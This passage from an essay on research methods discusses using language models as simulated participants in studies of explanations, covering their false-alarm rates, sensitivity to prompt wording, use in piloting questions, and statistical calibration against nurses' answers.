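The income task has a different weakness, because it had no condition with unexplained advice.

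There is also no obvious reason to expect language models to reproduce the overreliance that comes from people saving effort, because models don't get tired or lose pay by checking answers.

### Using simulated answers without trusting them

Simulated participants can also show differences that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of language models with people on 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

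Suppose a researcher has 100 possible improvements to an explanation, and 20 of them help. At those rates, a test with a model in place of people would pass about 16 of the 20 that help and 66 of the 80 that don't. About 20% of the improvements that passed would help, the same share as before the test. Some of the non-significant effects may have been real but too small for the original studies to detect. Even so, a high false-alarm rate is a serious problem in a field where most differences are small.

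How a researcher sets up the simulation can also change the answers. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that the answers depend on the personality described in the prompt, the prompt's wording, the order of the options and the response format. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley found that small changes in wording had little effect, with GPT-5 mini's most common answer staying the same in 148 of 150 cases. However, they tested only one model and changed at most five words. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately.

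Using simulated participants to improve a study before people take part is safer than using them to replace those people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the simulated participants' written reasoning to check whether different groups would understand a question as the researcher intended. The hospital could use a model this way to find confusing instructions, which is safer because nurses would still provide the results.

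A more ambitious approach corrects the model's answers with data from people. Suppose a model chooses the right patient in 85% of a large set of cases with display A. Nurses also judge a smaller random sample of those cases, and the model scores 12 percentage points higher than they do on that sample. The corrected estimate for nurses is therefore 73%. Hullman and colleagues favour this kind of statistical calibration for testing a hypothesis because, under stated assumptions, it avoids bias even when the model is wrong. It saves the hospital money only if the model's answers closely follow the nurses' from case to case; otherwise, the study needs nearly as many nurses as it would without the model.
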